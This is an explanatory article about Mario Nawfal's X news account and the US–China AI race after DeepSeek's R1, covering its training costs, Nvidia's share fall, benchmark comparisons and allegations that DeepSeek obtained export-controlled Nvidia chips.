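# Mario Nawfal's X account on the US–China AI race and DeepSeek

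## How Mario Nawfal's account works and what it said about AI and China

Mario Nawfal is a Lebanese-Australian entrepreneur who runs @MarioNawfal, a news account on X, Elon Musk's social network. The account had just under four million followers in early November 2026, according to SuperX, a service that tracks X profiles. It is an aggregator, meaning that it mainly rewrites and reposts other people's news and does little reporting of its own. A team of writers rewrites stories from newspapers, broadcasters and other X users and posts them under Nawfal's name. Nawfal also hosts X Spaces, live audio discussions that any X user can join, and records long video interviews with presidents and prime ministers.

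In NPR's *How Elon Musk’s favorite news influencer is capitalizing on his clout*, from April 2025, Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab said that if Nawfal shares a story, US policymakers are probably reading it and acting on it. Three months earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had triggered a sell-off in American technology shares and a debate over whether the United States was losing its lead in AI. Much of that debate used AI race framing, which presents AI development as a contest between the United States and China that one side will win.

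### DeepSeek's models and the chips

DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. V3 is a general language model. R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Both are open-weight models, which means anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. News reports often call such models "open source" instead, as NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, did when it tested DeepSeek's chatbot. A week after R1 came out, Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, lost $589 billion in market value in one day, according to the technology writer Leslie. Arguments about how DeepSeek built its models involved two other terms, "GPU-hour" and "distillation". A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour, and developers use it to measure and price training. Distillation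 means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

US export controls restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China. The Biden administration first imposed them in 2022 and, according to Fortune (2025), tightened them several times as companies found ways to make weaker chips that complied. Nvidia's H100 and H200 are full-strength chips, while the H800 and H20 are weaker versions for the Chinese market. The H20 was the most powerful chip Nvidia could still sell there in September 2024, according to *Nvidia shares fall and its Chinese rivals soar after Beijing urges AI* (Meyer, 2024).

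### From crypto to breaking news

Before he covered news, Nawfal started Froothie, an online shop for kitchen appliances, in 2013 and founded International Blockchain Consulting Group (IBC) in 2017. IBC's services include an incubator for cryptocurrency start-ups. He also hosted shows about the crypto market. In November 2022 he hosted a Space on the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and Musk joined it, which brought Nawfal tens of thousands of new followers. Late that year he hosted another Space about a missile explosion in Poland near the Ukrainian border. People with no interest in crypto listened, and Nawfal told NPR that this was when he saw the format's wider potential.

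The largest jump in followers that NPR describes came in the summer of 2023, during the revolt of Yevgeny Prigozhin, leader of the Wagner mercenary group, against Vladimir Putin. Musk called Nawfal's coverage the best he had seen so far and promoted his Space on the subject. The account gained over 300,000 followers in a day, an increase of more than half. Mert Can Bayar, who studies news influencers at the University of Washington, told NPR that after Hamas's attack on Israel that October, Nawfal got more views than the six news organisations with the most traffic on X combined, though he was not the biggest influencer on the story.

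Nawfal told NPR that his team writes over 100 posts a day and works around the clock. Ken Bensinger reported in The New York Times in December 2025 that Nawfal's media company, Citizen Journalism Network, had about 80 staff, including researchers and ghostwriters. A post under Nawfal's name, about China or anything else, may therefore be one that he did not write and does not remember.

### How a story becomes a post

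A writer on the team starts from a published story or another user's post. The account credits outlets including Vox, Politico, Fortune, Fox News, The Guardian and the BBC. The writer names the outlet but does not link to the article. If the source is another X user, the writer tags that user's account. Leaving out the link helps the post reach more users, because X's algorithm ranks posts with links lower in their feeds, as Bayar pointed out to NPR. Readers who want to compare the post with the original article have to search for it.

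The writer then gives the story an angle, sometimes one that wasn't in the original reporting. NPR traced one such post, which credited CNN and NPR and described some government employees as unwilling to do their jobs without "remote perks and desk naps". Neither outlet had mentioned perks or naps in its coverage of Trump's return-to-office order. Nawfal could not recall the post. He called the nap reference obviously humorous and harmless, and said his team had moved from a bland style to a tongue-in-cheek one, which was "improving retention". NPR could not verify the claim about retention.

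Nawfal's explanation is probably sincere, but it does not help readers much. They see CNN and NPR credited without links and cannot tell the news in the sentence from the joke.

Nawfal's team also wrote titles for his interview clips to attract clicks, including several in which a guest "reveals truth" about something. When NPR asked about these titles, Nawfal agreed that it was not his team's place to say what the truth is. He had already raised the issue with the staff member responsible, who told him that people click on videos with "the truth" in the title. Nawfal promised to have the titles fixed, but they had not changed when NPR published its story.

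Musk then amplifies some of the posts. NPR counted over 1,200 reposts and replies from Musk to Nawfal's account between August 2024 and early April 2025. That is about five a day, far more than for the other popular accounts he interacts with, and posts he interacts with often reach at least a million views. But if Nawfal's writers kept up 100 posts a day through those eight months, they published around 25,000, and Musk interacted with at most one in twenty.

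People who see Nawfal's account mainly through Musk's reposts see a selection with a clear slant. About half of the posts Musk interacted with were about him, his companies or his work at the White House, where he was then an adviser to President Trump. The rest repackaged news articles and other X posts, sometimes with commentary. Musk also has a stake in AI because he founded xAI, which competes with both OpenAI and DeepSeek.

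### The Reuters claim

In one example reported by NPR, Nawfal repeated a false claim in February 2025 that the news agency Reuters had engaged in "large scale social deception". The claim had already been on X for a week. It was based on a Defense Department contract with a different company that shares a corporate parent with Reuters. Musk reposted the claim within minutes, and Trump repeated it the next day.

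Nawfal did not invent the claim, but he spread it to a larger audience when it was already a week old. Bayar calls this kind of work "news brokering" and says that the brokers flourish in a crisis "because they don't do any screening", which lets them post many things in ten minutes. The Reuters case is in one respect worse than that description suggests, because the accusation, which was about a government contract, was not breaking news and there had been time to check it.

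Nawfal defends himself by saying that vetting is not his team's job. He gave NPR the example of reports about tunnels under a hospital in Gaza, asking how he could know whether the tunnels were there when even a reporter on the ground probably couldn't find out. He sets out what both sides are saying instead. This defence has some force for Gaza, since Israel has mostly barred reporters from the territory and outsiders often could not settle such questions at the time.

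The defence is much weaker for the Reuters claim. Which company held the contract is a matter of record, and presenting two sides would not have settled it. The defence also assumes that both sides appear, but in Nawfal's long interviews they often do not appear together. He tends not to interrupt or challenge his guests, several of whom repeated common Kremlin talking points. He has also interviewed Kosovo's president, Vjosa Osmani, who spoke about Russia's record of breaking peace agreements, so the series has some balance, but only for a viewer who watches all of it. Nawfal told NPR that journalists are good at pushing back when necessary, and that he is still trying to perfect this. On American politics, he no longer claims to be neutral. He said he used to be "balanced on everything" but has since become more supportive of the Trump administration.

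DeepSeek's own figure for the cost of its training run is in a public document, but in January 2025 outsiders largely could not see how many restricted chips the company had.

### Who pays

Nawfal told NPR that he takes no sponsorship for his political shows, and that his companies "only accept sponsorships for the crypto and AI shows". He said interviews with presidents are the "top of the funnel" that brings people to the channel, and some of those people may later listen to "your financial show, your AI show". He also said the shows have helped bring deals to his business, but would not give numbers. IBC's website lists media among its services and offers clients access to what the company calls the largest platform on X. Bensinger reported in The New York Times that IBC also sells paid posts by Nawfal on X and "shout-outs" on his streaming show, The Roundtable, and employs about 120 people.

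AI is therefore one of the two subjects on which Nawfal openly accepts money. This is not evidence that anyone paid for coverage of DeepSeek or China, and nothing in NPR's reporting suggests it. But his rule is hard to apply to DeepSeek, a story about both AI and American policy. The rule he stated also covers shows, and it is unclear whether it applies to posts. Nawfal also says in his X bio that he has invested in more than 700 start-ups, while *Mario Nawfal*, a short profile on the Improve the News Foundation's news site, gives the number as over 200. Neither figure comes with a list, so a reader cannot tell how many are AI companies or which of them a scare about Chinese competition would help or hurt.

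### What the record holds on AI and China

Nawfal's account has published a great deal, but the confirmed record of what it said about AI is tiny. The Improve the News Foundation attributes one sentence on the subject to Nawfal, "Trump's return could mean full throttle for AI development with zero speed limits." The site dates it 7 September 2025 and gives neither the original post nor any source that Nawfal relied on. The date looks doubtful because Trump had been back in office for more than seven months by then, and "could mean" fits better around the election of November 2024. The site may have recorded the day it logged the quotation.

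The tone is also unclear. "Zero speed limits" could express approval or a warning, and it is impossible to tell which without the rest of the post. The sentence is a forecast about American regulation and mentions no rival country, so it is not an example of AI race framing.

NPR recorded two passing remarks by Nawfal about China, neither about AI. He said that Beijing and London, like Moscow and New York, are more alike than people think, and that he wants to use his access to world leaders to bridge divides. He also complained that no media outlet would portray Xi Jinping as it would portray the leader of France. If anything, these remarks go against the idea of two competing blocs. But he made them in a conversation about his interviews with foreign leaders, so they are a poor guide to what one of the account's night-shift writers would post about Nvidia.

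Neither NPR nor the Improve the News Foundation reproduces any post, clip or Space by Nawfal about DeepSeek, the fall in Nvidia's shares, the chip controls, Chinese superiority or Chinese theft. SuperX gives totals for the account (279,621 posts by November 2026) but not the text of any post.

This is weak evidence that the account was silent on the subject, because NPR was studying Nawfal's relationship with Musk and had no particular reason to pick out posts about AI. At 100 posts a day, the account's writers would have published some 800 between R1's release on 20 January and Nvidia's fall on 27 January, and it would be odd if none of those posts mentioned the biggest technology story of the month. Musk also became an adviser to Trump on 20 January, so any post about DeepSeek went out when the account was most closely connected to the White House. The posting rate makes it likely that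 such posts existed, but we can't tell from it which claims they repeated, which outlets they credited, or whether they treated DeepSeek as a threat, a triumph or a joke. Guessing from Nawfal's politics would be no better, since there were admirers and critics of Trump on every side of the DeepSeek argument.

Some of this material may be permanently lost. A Space leaves no public audio unless its host recorded it, and a deleted post survives only if somebody archived it or took a screenshot. Screenshots are easy to fake, and anyone on X can copy a display name and profile picture. A post counts as Nawfal's only if it can be traced to the handle @MarioNawfal or, better, to the account's permanent numeric identifier, which SuperX lists as 1319287761048723458. A reader would still need to compare the post with the story it credits, because the desk-naps case shows that a post can name a source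 that doesn't contain its claim.

Three claims dominated the debate about DeepSeek in late January 2025: that it had matched American models for about $6 million, that it held 50,000 banned chips, and that it had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Each started with someone else, and it would be unfair to attribute any of them to Nawfal without a post from his account that repeats it.

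## Whether DeepSeek showed that China had caught up

In January 2025, "caught up" could mean that a Chinese company had the best model in the world, that one had the best open-weight model, or that Chinese models had a great many users. DeepSeek's R1 seemed to support all three claims, and few people distinguished between them. The evidence since then is good for the claim about open-weight models, fairly good for the claim about users, and poor for the claim about the best model.

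### R1's reception

R1 deserved much of the attention it got. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models, rates its reasoning on par with o1's, which OpenAI had released in full the month before. OpenAI sold access to o1 and kept its parameters private, while DeepSeek let anyone download R1 or chat with it for free. By 27 January, DeepSeek's app was the top free app in Apple's US App Store. The reported training cost was under $6 million. CTV News noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in 2023 that training its foundation models cost "much more" than $100 million.

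The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" on X, and Trump said it should be a "wake-up call" for American industry. Both remarks framed AI as a race more plainly than anything on record from Nawfal's account. The Sputnik comparison was too generous to DeepSeek, because the Soviet Union put a satellite into orbit before the United States did, while DeepSeek had matched o1, a model OpenAI was already selling. OpenAI had announced o1's successor, o3, in December.

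### What the $5.576 million paid for

The cost figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), so it concerns V3, the general model underneath R1. DeepSeek trained V3 in three stages. Pre-training, in which the model learns from a huge body of text, took 2.664 million GPU-hours. Extending the length of text it could handle took another 119,000, and post-training, which turns the raw model into a usable assistant, took 5,000. DeepSeek then assumed that an H800 chip rents for $2 an hour:

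2,788,000 GPU-hours × $2 = $5,576,000

With 2,048 chips running at once, that much chip time takes about 57 days. The $2 hourly rate per chip is a convention for converting chip time into dollars and may differ from what DeepSeek paid. At $3 an hour, the same run would cost $8.4 million.

The number of hours is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) includes a check based on scaling formulas, which use a model's size and the amount of text it learns from to estimate the computation it needs. The formulas give about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to DeepSeek's 2.8 million. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word), which avoids most of the arithmetic. DeepSeek also did much of the remaining arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise and faster to process.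 The check depends partly on DeepSeek's own account, because outsiders can count the parameters in the downloaded file but not the 14.8 trillion tokens that DeepSeek says it trained on.

DeepSeek disclosed that the figure covers only the official training run and excludes "prior research and ablation experiments", the trial runs in which researchers change one part of a design to see the effect. The figure also leaves out staff and data, and it counts the chips as a two-month rental, which is much cheaper than buying them. V3's post-training used outputs from a model in the R1 series, and the 5,000 GPU-hours counted for post-training can hardly include the cost of developing that model.

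R1 cost $294,000 to train, on top of roughly $6 million for its base model, V3, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. DeepSeek disclosed the figure in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. The training run used 512 H800 chips. At $2 per GPU-hour, $294,000 buys 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of what V3 needed.

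The two published figures add up to $5.87 million, so "under $6 million" was about right for the final training runs but far too low for building a company that could carry them out. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* gives estimates for V3 ranging from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, and the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated a much larger total for DeepSeek's hardware.

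The usual comparison with GPT-4 also exaggerates the gap. *LLMs4All* puts GPT-4's training cost at $50–100 million, which is lower than Altman's remark suggests. V3 also came 21 months after GPT-4, by which time the whole industry had learned to train more cheaply. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which V3 roughly matched, is a better comparison. Dario Amodei, chief executive of its maker, Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that it had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If that is right, DeepSeek's final run was several times cheaper than its American equivalent. That is impressive, but the saving is much smaller than the twentyfold or more that people inferred from Altman's figure.

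### The fall in Nvidia's shares

On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell about 17%. The company lost $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. American technology shares lost $1 trillion in total, according to Gul (2026) in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*.

Investors had valued Nvidia on the assumption that better AI would need ever more of its best chips. If a start-up could match o1 with a few million dollars' worth of time on weakened chips, American companies might be buying far more hardware than they needed, and would eventually stop. The timing was odd because DeepSeek had published V3's cost a month earlier. The new developments in late January were R1 and an app that investors could try on their own phones.

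Some replied that cheaper AI would raise demand for chips. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, cited the Jevons paradox, named after the economist who observed in the 1860s that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. Demand rises only if use grows faster than the computing needed per task falls. If each task needs a tenth of the computing, people have to run more than ten times as many tasks before chip sales go up. Reasoning models made higher sales more likely because their intermediate steps take more computing for every answer.

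Nvidia's revenue was $39.3 billion in the quarter that ended on 26 January 2025, the day before its share price fell. In November 2026 the company reported $115.8 billion for its latest quarter, almost three times as much, and Xinhua reported that about 93% of it came from data centers. The share price had recovered long before then, and Nvidia was worth $4 trillion by July 2025.

The investors who sold because they expected demand to shrink were wrong. It is harder to say whether Nadella was right about the reason. Nvidia's sales might have tripled anyway because American companies kept training larger models, and we can't tell from the revenue figures how much demand came from that and how much came from cheap models.

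### The best model

*How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) to compare open-weight models with closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer's service. The gap was smallest around R1's release, so R1 came out at an unusually good moment for China. By 2026, open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance.

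The US government runs its own tests through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2025 CAISI found DeepSeek's models behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. That November it judged Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, to be the best Chinese model so far, though still behind the leading American models.

The most detailed of these evaluations covers DeepSeek V4 Pro. By DeepSeek's own results, V4 was about as good as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI (2026) put it eight months behind, level with GPT-5. CAISI combined many benchmarks into a single measure using a method from educational testing. Each model has an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of answering correctly is σ(θ − δ), where σ rises from 0 to 1 as ability increases relative to difficulty. CAISI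 then found the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. V4 scored 800 on the resulting scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were more than ten times V4's.

The gap was very uneven across subjects:

| Benchmark | What it tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 97% | 100% |
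| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 90% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 74% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 79% |
| PortBench (non-public) | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% | 71% |

CAISI is part of a government that wants American companies to win, and it wrote two of the three benchmarks on which V4 did worst. But it chose all the benchmarks before seeing any results, and it ran V4 with DeepSeek's recommended settings. *How far behind are open models?* also found a wider gap on private benchmarks. Chinese developers may be training with well-known tests in mind, or the newer tests may measure skills at which their models are weaker, such as long independent work. Either would mean DeepSeek's own comparisons made V4 look better than it was.

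Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, came closer. In *Kimi K3* (2026), the testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 57 on its general index, similar to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. On a private set of office tasks, such as building spreadsheets and presentations from thousands of files, K3 came second with an Elo rating of 1,543, behind Claude Fable 5 with 1,574. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of 31 points means that K3 would win about 46% of head-to-head comparisons with Fable 5.

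In hacking, however, K3 scored 32.2%, while top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. K3 still did better than GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, in the joint tests by CAISI and its British counterpart. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), put China six to eight months behind overall.

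In October 2026, the rankings made the gap between US and Chinese AI look almost closed. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, put it at around 3%, the lowest on record, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Later that month, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 55 and ranked fourth of 215 models in Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Then Artificial Analysis revised its index. 祁 (2026) reported in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* that by early December K3.1 Pro was twelfth with 47 points, and no Chinese model was in the top ten. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon had 62 each. New rivals can lower a model's rank but not its score, so the new test caused the drop to 47. 祁, who runs an AI start-up, thinks the revision was fair because it added real software engineering, scientific tasks and more unpublished questions,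 which are closer to what people now want from these models.

Ordinary users see a smaller difference. Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, had no Chinese model in its overall top 20 in the week of 16 November, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). But Kimi K3, a Chinese model in 22nd place, was rated 1,488, against 1,527 for the leader, Gemini 4 Carbon. On the usual scale, that means people would prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time. These votes measure preference, and many of the questions are probably easy enough for either model to answer well.

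Estimates of the gap in late 2026 therefore depend heavily on the tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives one of the smallest, based on how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already reached. By that measure, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December. The difference in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. 祁 cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. At that rate, a six-month lag covers nearly twice as much progress as it used to.

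No Chinese model came first on any of these general measures. Gul thinks this is the wrong test, because China has dozens of companies that can each lead in a different field. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, has come close to leading in video with its Seedance model. This is a reasonable point about competition, but it means giving up the claim that frightened people in 2025, that China had caught up in general-purpose models.

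### The best open-weight model

On open-weight models, the enthusiasts of January 2025 were right and still are. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) gives a timeline of important open-weight releases. One of the seven releases before V3 was Chinese, compared with ten of the eleven from V3 to August 2026. The exception was OpenAI's gpt-oss. The selection is Lambert's own, but only a very different one would reverse the pattern.

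Other Chinese labs soon joined DeepSeek among the leading developers of open-weight models. CAISI found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 had probably been the best open-weight model when Z.ai released it in June, with abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2 from the previous December. McGuire thought Kimi K3 had taken the lead a month later. In October Moonshot promised to release K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, and Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, expected it to take the lead next. Raschka put Amazon's Ergo, an American rival, 177 days behind the closed models, nearly twice K3.1 Pro's lag.

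These models are also not far behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute, put the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) went further and declared in September that open models had caught up on capability and price. It put the best open model three points behind the best closed one, at 60% of the price. Mozilla has long campaigned for open software, and it relied on Artificial Analysis's index from before the October revision.

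The price advantage has become less reliable too. CAISI found V4 cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American match, on five of seven benchmarks. But Kimi K3 cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8 on Artificial Analysis's office tasks and took nearly an hour per task. Kimi K3 is free to download but too large for an ordinary computer. McGuire points out that it needs advanced data-center chips, almost all of which come from American firms, so a free Chinese model still brings Nvidia business.

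### Who uses Chinese models

R1 had 10.9 million downloads by September 2025, more than any other open-weight model on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Chinese models then made up about 41% of open-model downloads over a year, according to Hugging Face figures in 虎嗅网's *中美大模型2026年差距判断* (2026). Gul reports that within a year of releasing its first model, the phone maker Xiaomi accounted for nearly a fifth of all text processed on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models.

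These figures show that many developers choose Chinese models, but they overstate China's share of all AI use. Download counts don't measure how much a model is used afterwards. OpenRouter's customers shop around, and its totals leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. In June 2026, 虎嗅网 still put ChatGPT far ahead among consumers worldwide. The leading app in China was ByteDance's Doubao, with 155 million weekly users.

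## Whether DeepSeek evaded the chip export controls, and whether the controls failed

DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's weaker H800 chips. Some Americans concluded that the company must be hiding banned chips. Others believed DeepSeek and concluded that the export controls were useless, since a Chinese company had matched o1 without the best hardware. The two claims circulated together, although a company that doesn't need banned chips has little reason to smuggle them.

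DeepSeek very probably trained V3 and R1 on H800s it bought legally. For V4, from April 2026, it almost certainly used Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The US bars those chips from China, but nobody has published proof that the ones DeepSeek used were there.

### The 50,000 H100s

The best-known version of the smuggling claim came from Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplied training data to American labs. In January 2025 he told CNBC, "My understanding is that DeepSeek has about 50,000 H100s", and added that the company couldn't talk about them because of the export controls. He gave no source. On 27 January Musk replied "Obviously" to a clip of the interview on X (McKenna, 2025, *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek*). Musk offered no evidence either, and no known post from Nawfal's account repeats the figure. Nvidia contradicted Wang, also on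 27 January, saying that DeepSeek's work relied on computing power that fully complied with the controls.

Four days later SemiAnalysis published a more detailed estimate. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100, H800, H20 and H200. This was "not the same as 50,000 H100, as some have claimed". About 10,000 were H800s and another 10,000 were H100s. The remaining 30,000 were H20s, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS. Some of the H20s may still have been on order.

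Chinese companies could legally buy H800s until October 2023 and H20s until April 2025. If the estimate is right, up to 40,000 of the 50,000 chips could have been bought legally, and only the H100s were banned throughout. DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, also had 10,000 older A100s, which it bought in 2021, before the controls began.

Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis had already posted the total of 50,000 Hopper chips on X in November 2024, and Wang probably got it from that post or from the same people. Misstating it as 50,000 banned chips was an easy mistake. As Sherwood News' *The trillion-dollar mystery surrounding DeepSeek’s Nvidia GPUs* (2025) points out, people in the industry often measure computing power in "H100 equivalents". An H800 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so engineers can treat the two chips as nearly the same, even though they differ under export law.

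The 10,000 H100s would still be a serious violation if they exist. SemiAnalysis relied on anonymous sources for its claim about them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wants stricter controls, also wrote in January 2025 that smugglers had very likely supplied some of DeepSeek's chips. Sherwood News mentioned reports that intermediaries were smuggling H100s into China, but knew of no evidence that DeepSeek had bought any.

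A stock of 50,000 chips wouldn't contradict the V3 paper. The 2,048 chips in the training run would be about 4% of that total, and High-Flyer used the same hardware for trading. Patel and colleagues estimate that server spending totaled about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million in operating costs. Both estimates cover the whole business, not just V3.

There is also good evidence that DeepSeek did train V3 on H800s. Nvidia had limited H800s to exchanging data at about half the speed of H100s. Chips that train a model together exchange data constantly, so slow links leave them idle. DeepSeek set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processor cores for moving data, and scheduled transfers while the other cores were calculating. CSIS, following the analyst Ben Thompson, notes that such methods are ideal for chips with slow links. A company with plenty of H100s would have had much less reason to develop them.

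Nvidia's own records support what DeepSeek had said about its chips. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) reports that John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House China committee, cited them in a January 2026 letter accusing Nvidia of helping DeepSeek get more out of its H800s.

### The Blackwell allegation

In December 2025 the technology news site The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. Its unnamed sources said that data centers in countries where Nvidia may sell Blackwells installed the chips and passed inspection, and that smugglers then took the servers apart and shipped them to China, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025). DeepSeek did not respond. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it had seen no substantiation of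 such "phantom datacenters" and that the idea "seems far-fetched", but that it pursues any tip it receives.

Two months later a senior Trump administration official, also unnamed, repeated the core of the story to Reuters (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). The official said the Blackwells were probably in DeepSeek's data center in Inner Mongolia and that DeepSeek was expected to remove technical traces of them. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek again did not respond.

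Sources disagreed about which chips DeepSeek used to train V4, which it released in April. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's Ascend chips to train the model, while ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* concluded that DeepSeek had still trained it on Nvidia chips and that Huawei's could run the finished model. Quartz (2026) reported that DeepSeek had used Huawei's chips for some of the training, but that the share was unknown.

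Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* provided the first public technical evidence in November 2026. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit, examined the models' published parameters. Before training, a developer sets a model's parameters to random numbers, which software generates from a starting value called a seed. The chip's cores share this work, so the same seed produces a different arrangement on a chip with a different number of cores. Training changes the numbers but leaves faint traces of the originals. DePue searched for the combination of seed and chip layout that best reproduced those traces.

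The search covered about 6 trillion combinations, so some were bound to match by luck. The best of *N* random scores should be roughly √(2 ln *N*) standard deviations above the average, or 7.7 for 6 trillion. DePue allowed for about 8. The strongest match for each of six Chinese models, including both versions of V4 and Kimi K3, was between 49 and 1,385. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. It correctly matched V3 to Hopper chips, though it can't distinguish an H800 from an H100.

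This is very strong evidence that DeepSeek started V4 on Blackwells, and it would be strange to set up a model on those chips and then train it entirely on others. But the evidence doesn't indicate where the Blackwells were. "US export controls restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it," the investor Stephen Wu said in China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). A company in Shenzhen can log in to Nvidia chips in Malaysia without anyone breaking the rules.

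The type of Blackwell chip gives a weak hint about whether DeepSeek used smuggled chips or rented them abroad. The smaller model, V4-Flash, matched the B200 or B300, which Nvidia sells in servers of eight. According to sources cited by Tom's Hardware, smugglers prefer servers like these because they are easier to hide than the big GB200 racks. V4 Pro matched the GB200 or GB300, which would be easier to rent abroad than to smuggle into Inner Mongolia in pieces. DeepSeek may have done both.

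Nvidia's doubts about smuggling deserve limited weight because the company wants permission to sell more chips to China. According to *Заборонені чіпи Nvidia стоять за найпотужнішими моделями штучного інтелекту в Китаї* (Сизов, 2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also left in November 2026 after admitting to a relationship with an executive of Megaspeed, a company linked to chip smuggling. Сизов also cites an estimate by Epoch AI that about two million advanced chips reached China in 2024 and 2025 through schemes that hid their destination. If that estimate is roughly right, smuggling on the scale DeepSeek would need is plausible. That is a reason to take the allegation seriously, but proof would still require evidence that places the chips in China.

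### What the rules allowed

Whether DeepSeek's success discredits the controls depends on which controls were in force when it got its chips. They changed often:

| Nvidia chips | US rules on sales to China |
|---|---|
| A100, H100 | Ban from October 2022 |
| A800, H800 | Legal until October 2023 |
| H20 | Restricted in April 2025, allowed again from July 2025 |
| H200 | Sales approved in December 2025, with a 25% share for the US government |
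| Blackwell and Rubin, the newest generations | Ban still in force in November 2026 |

The original rules had a large loophole because they covered only chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of links to other chips. Nvidia only had to reduce one of the two. It made the A800 by blowing tiny fuses on the A100 to slow its links, and made the H800 by lightly redesigning the H100. Officials had expected such chips to take years. Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the mistake by December 2022, but it did not correct the rules until October 2023. In roughly that period, Nvidia sold over $9 billion of products in China, though not all were for AI. The legal chips were good enough that there was almost no demand for large-scale smuggling.

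When the Trump administration restricted the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge, according to Fortune (2025). The H20 is slower than the H100 at training but faster at running a finished model, so the restriction mattered most to companies with many users. The administration reversed the restriction in July, but Chinese regulators then questioned Nvidia about the H20's security and discouraged companies from buying it.

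The H200 had similar trouble. President Trump approved sales in December 2025, but Reuters reported in February that conditions on the approvals were holding up shipments. By September Nvidia was sending some chips to China again under tight terms, according to *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* (Fadilpasic, 2026). Beijing was still hesitant in November. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, argues that China eventually wants Nvidia out of its market but needs its chips for now (EconoTimes, *China Seeks to Push Out Nvidia but Still Needs U.S. AI Chips*).

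American officials have meanwhile turned their attention to Chinese companies' access to chips outside China. In June 2026 they issued guidance to stop Chinese companies from buying Blackwells through foreign subsidiaries, according to *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026). *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a US agency began mapping the legal rental of Nvidia chips abroad in August, after Kimi K3 came out.

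### Whether the controls failed

V3 is a poor test of the controls because DeepSeek trained it on chips from the year when the 2022 rules had a loophole. CSIS therefore attributes V3's success largely to those flawed rules, and still thinks export controls can slow China down.

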